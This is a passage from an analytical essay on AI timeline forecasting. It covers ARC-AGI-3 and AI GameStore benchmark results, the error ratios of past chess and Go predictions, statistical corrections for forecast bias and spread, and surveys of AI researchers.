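The Olympiad takes place every July, so an AI that becomes good enough in August can't be tested there for another eleven months. This delay hardly matters for a forecast made twenty years ahead, but it could make an accurate two-year forecast look nearly a year too early, an error ratio of about 1.5.

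Contests also show how quickly AI can match people at a whole skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* records that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. AI has since probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so Cowen's estimate was right or slightly too long.

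Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that people who extrapolate trends had long expected this in 2026 or 2027. If so, it is another success for trend extrapolation, but the evidence would be stronger with a list of who made the prediction and when.

Forecasting is closer to ordinary professional work than Olympiad mathematics is, because forecasters have to find and weigh messy evidence. But someone else writes the question, and once the outcome is known, each answer gets an exact score.

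### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games that ARC Prize built to measure how well AI learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

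The designers tried to make general knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. The designers also tested whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would suggest that the games were too similar.

Earlier ARC tests presented coloured puzzles to the AI as grids of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers to the colours without being told which was which. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen many similar puzzles in training.

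Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the number of actions a player takes, so a player who tries everything at random scores badly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in scores from March to early July would have expected the test to remain unsolved for years.

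Part of the jump may come from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. Preserving the reasoning also made the amount of reasoning matter much less. At the lowest reasoning setting, the model scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% with the standard software. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in retaining reasoning from one move to the next.

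A forecasting question such as "Will AI score 80% by September?" would have had two correct answers, depending on the setup. ARC Prize now reports the two setups separately. The standard one makes it easier to compare companies, while the other shows what a customer could get from the model.

Contrary to ARC Prize's expectation, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human standard, averaging 52% fewer per level. The comparison slightly favors the model because thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. But the model wrote compact notes about how objects moved and used them to plan whole sequences of moves, so it clearly wasn't winning by trying everything.

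The result weakens the claim that AI can't learn unfamiliar games, but it doesn't fully contradict Epoch AI's finding that models barely improved over 30 plays of a board game. Most ARC games take a person only a few minutes, and the main task is to discover how they work. In the board game, the models already had the rules and needed to develop a better strategy over many hours. A worker in a new job has to discover how things work and also develop better strategies over time.

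ARC Prize doesn't take the result as proof of general AI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. By that definition, success at one kind of small game is necessary but far from enough.

Each ARC test has lasted less time than the one before. The original lasted about five years, its successor about 15 months at most, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. But three tests by one organisation are a small sample, and companies may have become better at preparing for this kind of test. How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how hard its designers made it, as well as on how fast AI improves.

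### The AI GameStore

A broader sample of games would make a better reference class than games from one studio. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence by how well an AI learns any game that people might design for other people to enjoy. They argue that games prepare people for real situations and so, taken together, require almost every human skill. Like Togelius's proposed test, theirs uses popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, but in simplified versions written by a language model, which avoids copyright problems and makes the games easier to test.

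The researchers began with 7,500 games and selected popular ones that a person could play within a few minutes. A language model wrote a new version of each, and human testers suggested corrections until it worked properly. This took about half an hour per game, so the researchers can keep adding games as models master the old ones. They keep 90% of the games private to stop companies from training on them.

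For the first test, 106 people each played ten of the 100 games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score and took at least 12 times as long, even though the game paused every second to give the models time to process. The models had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaved.

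Ying and colleagues calculated the 8.5% figure as a geometric mean across the games, which gives great weight to very low scores, and they counted any score below 1% of the human level as 1%. Suppose a model scores 1% on 35 games and 25% on the other 65. Its geometric mean is about 8%, although its ordinary average is almost 17%. The models were far behind humans on either measure, but the 8.5% figure is low partly because they made almost no progress in about a third of the games.

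The models are also old. They included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who cites the low score as evidence that general AI is far away should first check how current models score.

The AI GameStore has less selection bias than a list of famous victories, and its games are more varied than those of ARC-AGI-3. But its filters removed games that are long or need a lot of specialised knowledge, and many jobs are hard for these reasons. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their collection covers only casual digital games, a small part of what they want to measure.

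### Work without an agreed score

None of the four classes covers work that people can't agree how to score, such as explaining why a war happened, where historians disagree about which book does it best. It is hard to forecast when AI will do such work well, because nobody would know when to count the forecast as correct. So almost all past AI forecasts are about tasks with clear outcomes, which are also the tasks that companies can most easily train AI to do.

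This could make AI look closer to general ability than it is. ARC Prize argued in April that current reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. If that is right, AI can keep reaching forecast test scores early while improving slowly elsewhere. Williams likewise suggests, after the Riemann proof, that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

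Even benchmarks that imitate real work leave out much of what makes it difficult. RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its problems are tidy and give quick feedback. Real researchers work with millions of lines of code and several projects at once, and have to decide which problems are worth solving. A model can beat the human standard on RE-Bench without being able to run a research programme.

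One solution is to let people judge the result. The Millennium question had a panel of five mathematicians decide whether AI's help had been substantial. LEAP will consider general AI to have arrived when more than half of its panel agrees. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that general AI had arrived. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

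Forecasting questions settled by judges can cover work that no test measures, but they also require the forecaster to predict what the judges will think. Two panels could watch the same AI run the same company and give dates several years apart for when it reached the milestone.

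## Correcting a forecast of general AI for past errors

Past errors can justify two different changes to a new forecast. If old forecasts mostly erred in one direction, the new date should shift in the other. If they missed by a lot in both directions, the date should stay the same and the range around it should widen. Changing a forecast from 2050 to 2041 assumes that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late, while widening the range around 2050 assumes only that they are less accurate than they think.

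People often shift a forecast earlier or later when their evidence supports widening its range of dates. In 2023 Scott Alexander reviewed three sets of forecasts in Asterisk, thought none of them very good, and still concluded that AI able to do anything people can do was probably 10 to 40 years away. He worried that readers would move the date anyway, either later because they remembered that bad forecasters fall for hype or sooner because they remembered that bad forecasters get blindsided. He also pointed out that many forecasters have already adjusted for their own biases.

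### Calculating the shift

We can use the natural logarithms of the error ratios to calculate their geometric mean and measure how much the errors scatter. The logarithm is 0 for a perfect forecast and positive if the event came later than forecast.

The table applies this to five well-known forecasts about chess and Go. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, guessed around 1980 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 2011.

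| Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess, 1957 | 10 | 40 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Thompson, chess, about 1980 | 31 | 17 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| Hut, Go, 1997 | 100 | 19 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| Yamashita, Go, 2011 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Coulom, Go, 2014 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | −1.61 |

The calculation then takes four steps:

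1. The mean of the logarithms is −0.45. Converting back, e^−0.45 = 0.64, so on average the events took 64% as long as forecast.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the logarithms scatter, is 1.29.
3. Dividing by the square root of the number of forecasts gives the uncertainty in the mean: 1.29 ÷ √5 = 0.58.
4. For five cases, a 95% interval extends 2.78 times that far on each side of the mean, from −2.05 to 1.15. As a factor, that is 0.13 to 3.2.

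The interval easily includes a factor of 1, which would leave the wait unchanged, so these forecasts don't establish any shift. The LEAP panel's central date for general AI, if it arrives this century, is 2050, which is 24 years from 2026. Multiplying that wait by 0.64 gives 2041, but the ends of the interval give 2029 and about 2102. If the true factor is 0.64 and errors continue to vary this much, ruling out a factor of 1 would take about 34 independent forecasts.

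A small shift could still be the best guess. Suppose a reader, before seeing any forecasts, thought there was about a two-thirds chance that the average factor was between 0.67 and 1.5, where 1 is perfect. Combining that belief with the data gives the five forecasts about a third of the weight and makes the factor 0.86. That moves the panel's date from 2050 to 2047, the year superforecasters already gave.

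### Calculating the range

Uncertainty about the average error is different from uncertainty about the next forecast. Even if forecasters had no tendency to be early or late, any single forecast could still be badly wrong. To get a range for a new forecast, we multiply and divide its wait by

exp(t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of past forecasts, and t depends on how much of the probability the range should cover. With five forecasts, t is 0.74 for the middle half of outcomes and 1.53 for the middle 80%. The factors are then 2.9 and 8.7. A forecast that something will happen in ten years becomes:

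| Correction | Central wait | Middle half of outcomes | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen only | 10 years | 3.5–29 years | 1.1–87 years |
| Shift and widen | 6.4 years | 2.2–18 years | 0.7–56 years |

A 95% range would run from about ten weeks to five centuries, which is no use to anyone.

### Why the sample matters more than the arithmetic

The formulas assume that the forecasts are a random sample from a large group of forecasts similar to the new one. These five are not a random sample, because they are famous, mostly for being wrong. Leaving out one of them can also change the answer a lot. The factor is 0.64 with all five, 0.40 without Simon and Newell's forecast, and 0.86 without the forecast by Hut, who was not an AI researcher.

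The forecasts aren't independent either, since three of them depend on when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If it had won in 2021 instead of 2016, the factor would be 0.98 and the apparent lean would vanish. The interval of 0.13 to 3.2 doesn't account for any of this, so the average is even more uncertain than that very wide interval suggests. The spread, however, is probably too large. Large errors are easier to remember than small ones, so the typical forecast was probably more accurate than these five.

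A larger sample supports that. Adding Thompson to the sixteen dated forecasts from chess, Go and shogi gives an average factor of about 0.75, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.2. This uses the middle of any range and counts McCarthy's ratio of "above 1.5" as 1.5. The larger sample still doesn't establish a shift, and 14 of the 17 forecasts depend on two matches. But the spread is much smaller, with the factor for the middle half of outcomes falling from 2.9 to 1.9.

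The middle half of the expert panel's forecast for general AI runs from 2039 to 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Applying the error factor of 1.9 to the panel's central date gives a similar range, about 2039 to 2071. An error factor based on the five famous forecasts would have given 2034 to 2094. A reader who widens the panel's range because "experts got chess and Go wrong" is therefore relying mainly on the most notorious errors.

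The case for widening a forecast's range is stronger at the extremes. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected advanced AI in 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. Applying the scatter of the 17 game forecasts would widen that range to about 2030 to 2206. Some forecasters already give ranges nearly that wide. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave an 80% range for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195, and widening it further would add almost nothing.

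Shifting a forecast's date usually changes the width of its range too, so new evidence can leave a forecaster less certain than before. Doubling every wait moves the panel's middle half to 2052–2104, which is twice as wide. The AI Futures Project gave another reason that a range can widen, in reply to a reader's question about its own model. If progress is slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more years, and computing power and the workforce grow more slowly in the model's later years.

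### Ken Thompson and the 2012 audience

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Thirty-three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were due to attend. During a panel discussion, someone asked Thompson when computers would beat people at Go.

Thompson answered by recalling a world computer chess championship in about 1980, where the participants discussed when a program would beat the human champion. He said that he had predicted 2011 and that everyone else had been far too optimistic. The moderator then asked the audience for a show of hands on how long Go would take, starting at about 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. A fair number of people chose ten years, and one man chose less than ten, mentioning progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than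 four years later.

This seems to be a clear case of a correction that made a forecast worse. Chess forecasters had been too optimistic, so a group of distinguished computer scientists allowed for optimism about Go, where forecasts turned out to be too pessimistic. But the episode didn't really support adding time even for chess. Deep Blue won in 1997, so Thompson's guess was 14 years too late. A colleague who had said 1990 would have missed by only seven years, and by almost the same factor as Thompson (1.7 against 1.8).

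There are also good objections to treating the vote as a forecast. "Ten years" could mean within ten years or in about ten years, and people seem to have understood it differently. Someone who expected success in eight years might have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten". Many people never raised a hand. Counting down from a high number also tends to push answers up, because people respond before they hear the shorter options. The question also didn't make clear how good the human opponents had to be, which mattered because programs could already beat strong amateurs.

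The audience was probably still too pessimistic, since those problems don't easily explain why so few people chose a short wait. Thompson's story may have contributed to the pessimism, but nobody polled a similar audience that hadn't heard it. Most of the audience were also not experts on Go programs. Anyone who had followed the programs' ranks could have extended the trend and predicted a wait of about five years.

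### Moving every forecast at once

A better way to test a shift is to apply it to a complete set of forecasts and see whether the score improves. Levermore did this with the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. He recalculated the Brier score with the experts' predicted time for every task lengthened by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, and then with it shortened by the same factors.

The second column of scores below is recalculated from his published table, with his rounding rule applied and any chance below 10% treated as 10%.

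| Change to every forecast | Levermore's score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| No change | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Counting any chance below 10% as zero exactly reproduces Levermore's figures for later dates, so he may have used a different rule for those dates. Either way, the unchanged forecasts score best, but the recalculated differences are small for a set of only 32 tasks.

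No single shift could help much, because the errors went both ways. Shortening every forecast by a factor of 1.2 raises the chance of beating people at Angry Birds from 50% to 90%, though AI hadn't done it. Lengthening every forecast by the same factor lowers the chances of sorting long lists and answering factual questions from 50% to 10%, though AI had done both. A correction would have to treat games and language differently to improve the score, and in 2016 nobody had the evidence to do that.

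Levermore took the result as a slight reason to trust the experts' unresolved forecasts, and to doubt anyone whose dates differed from theirs by more than a factor of 1.5. That advice would have been wrong for the two mathematical tasks, which AI managed decades before the experts' dates. The test couldn't detect such errors because it covered only the first five and a half years. A 2016 forecast of general AI gave a date decades away, so it resembled the mathematics forecasts more than the ones Levermore could score.

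### Dates that recede

Some forecasts put human-level AI the same number of years away no matter when they are made. Alexander cites Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always expect human-level AI in about 30 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) likewise remarked in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when people are asked.

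If forecasters always predicted the same number of years, past error ratios would be useless for correcting a forecast. If someone always answers "30 years", the ratio of actual to predicted time is 2 when they are asked sixty years before the event, which looks like hype. Thirty years before, it is 1, which looks like foresight. Three years before, it is 0.1, which looks like a failure to see the event coming. The forecaster has learned nothing between these answers, and the ratio depends only on when they were asked.

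The surveys of AI researchers allow a direct check, because similar groups of researchers answered nearly the same questions several times. The table combines results from Alexander, from Zhang and colleagues, and from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). It covers narrow tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of every occupation.

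| Forecast | Surveys compared | How the date moved |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks (median change) | 2016 and 2022 | 3 years later |
| HLMI, different people | 2016 and 2019 | 2 years later (2058 to 2060) |
| HLMI, the same 49 people | 2016 and 2019 | 14 years later (2062 to 2076) |
| HLMI, mostly different people | 2016 and 2022 | 1 year earlier (2061 to 2060) |
| HLMI, mostly different people | 2022 and 2023 | 13 years earlier (2060 to 2047) |
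| Full automation | 2016 and 2022 | 28 years later (2136 to 2164) |
| Full automation | 2022 and 2023 | 48 years earlier (2164 to 2116) |

The 2016 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) appears as both 2058 and 2061 because the researchers combined the answers in different ways. The new respondents in 2019 were also asked about a slightly easier target, 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of all tasks, which may hide some shift toward later dates.

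The predicted dates for the narrow tasks receded at half the speed of Platt's Law, although the dates for the two mathematical tasks and for writing a bestselling novel moved much earlier. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly receded between 2016 and 2022 when researchers surveyed different people each time. The 49 people who answered both times pushed their date back by four times as many years as had passed, but the sample is so small that this change could easily be due to chance.

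If a forecast date slips steadily by r years for every year that passes, the true wait is the forecast wait divided by (1 − r). A slip of half a year per year doubles the wait and moves the panel's forecast from 2050 to 2074. But this correction fails as soon as the trend changes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. Extrapolating that shift would have put it in 2025.

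Forecast dates for general AI have since mostly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters have therefore already made some of the correction that AlphaGo and recent AI results in mathematics seem to justify. Before applying an error ratio from an old forecast to a new one, a reader should check whether the forecaster has already changed their mind.

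Some changes in forecasts are just instability. Alexander reports that the Metaculus crowd's date for a fairly easy version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell again in spring 2022, when new results mostly confirmed what people already suspected.

The wording of a question can matter as much as any of these changes. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers who gave a number of years put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This factor of 2 between two versions of one question is larger than the shift of 0.64 from the famous game forecasts. Correcting a survey date for past errors therefore requires old forecasts that came from the same kind of question.

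### Whose long forecast to trust

A reader could adopt the dates given by people who were right about recent milestones, instead of adjusting everyone's date. The advantage is that the reader can identify these people without waiting for general AI. The method works only if people who forecast accurately over a year or two also do so over decades.

So far there is little evidence that forecasters' short-term accuracy is related to their long-term views or accuracy. The 2022 tournament found almost no link between short-term accuracy and long-term views. In the survey about 2025, according to Epoch AI, people who expected HLMI later did slightly better than those who expected it earlier, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term forecasters and found no evidence either way.

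Benchmark forecasts often can't show who is right about general AI, because people who disagree about it may expect the same scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that respondents' accuracy on benchmarks would only "naively" support their early dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

A near-term milestone can help show which of two forecasts of general AI is better only if the forecasts imply different probabilities of reaching it. Someone who expects general AI in 2028 should expect AI to be doing most AI research before that year, while someone who expects general AI in 2050 probably shouldn't. If both state their probabilities in advance, the outcome will support one forecast over the other. But a forecaster who is right about AI research could still be wrong about how soon AI will learn other work, such as plumbing.

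Checking whether someone's long-term forecasts are consistent also helps. After the 2022 tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave at least even odds of general AI by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Two extra years can't explain that difference. Some of them had no settled view, so choosing those who were most accurate on short-term questions wouldn't produce a reliable long-term date.

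The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different long-term views from everyone else. Until then, the best evidence on individual forecasters covers about three years, while the panel's central date for general AI is 24 years away.
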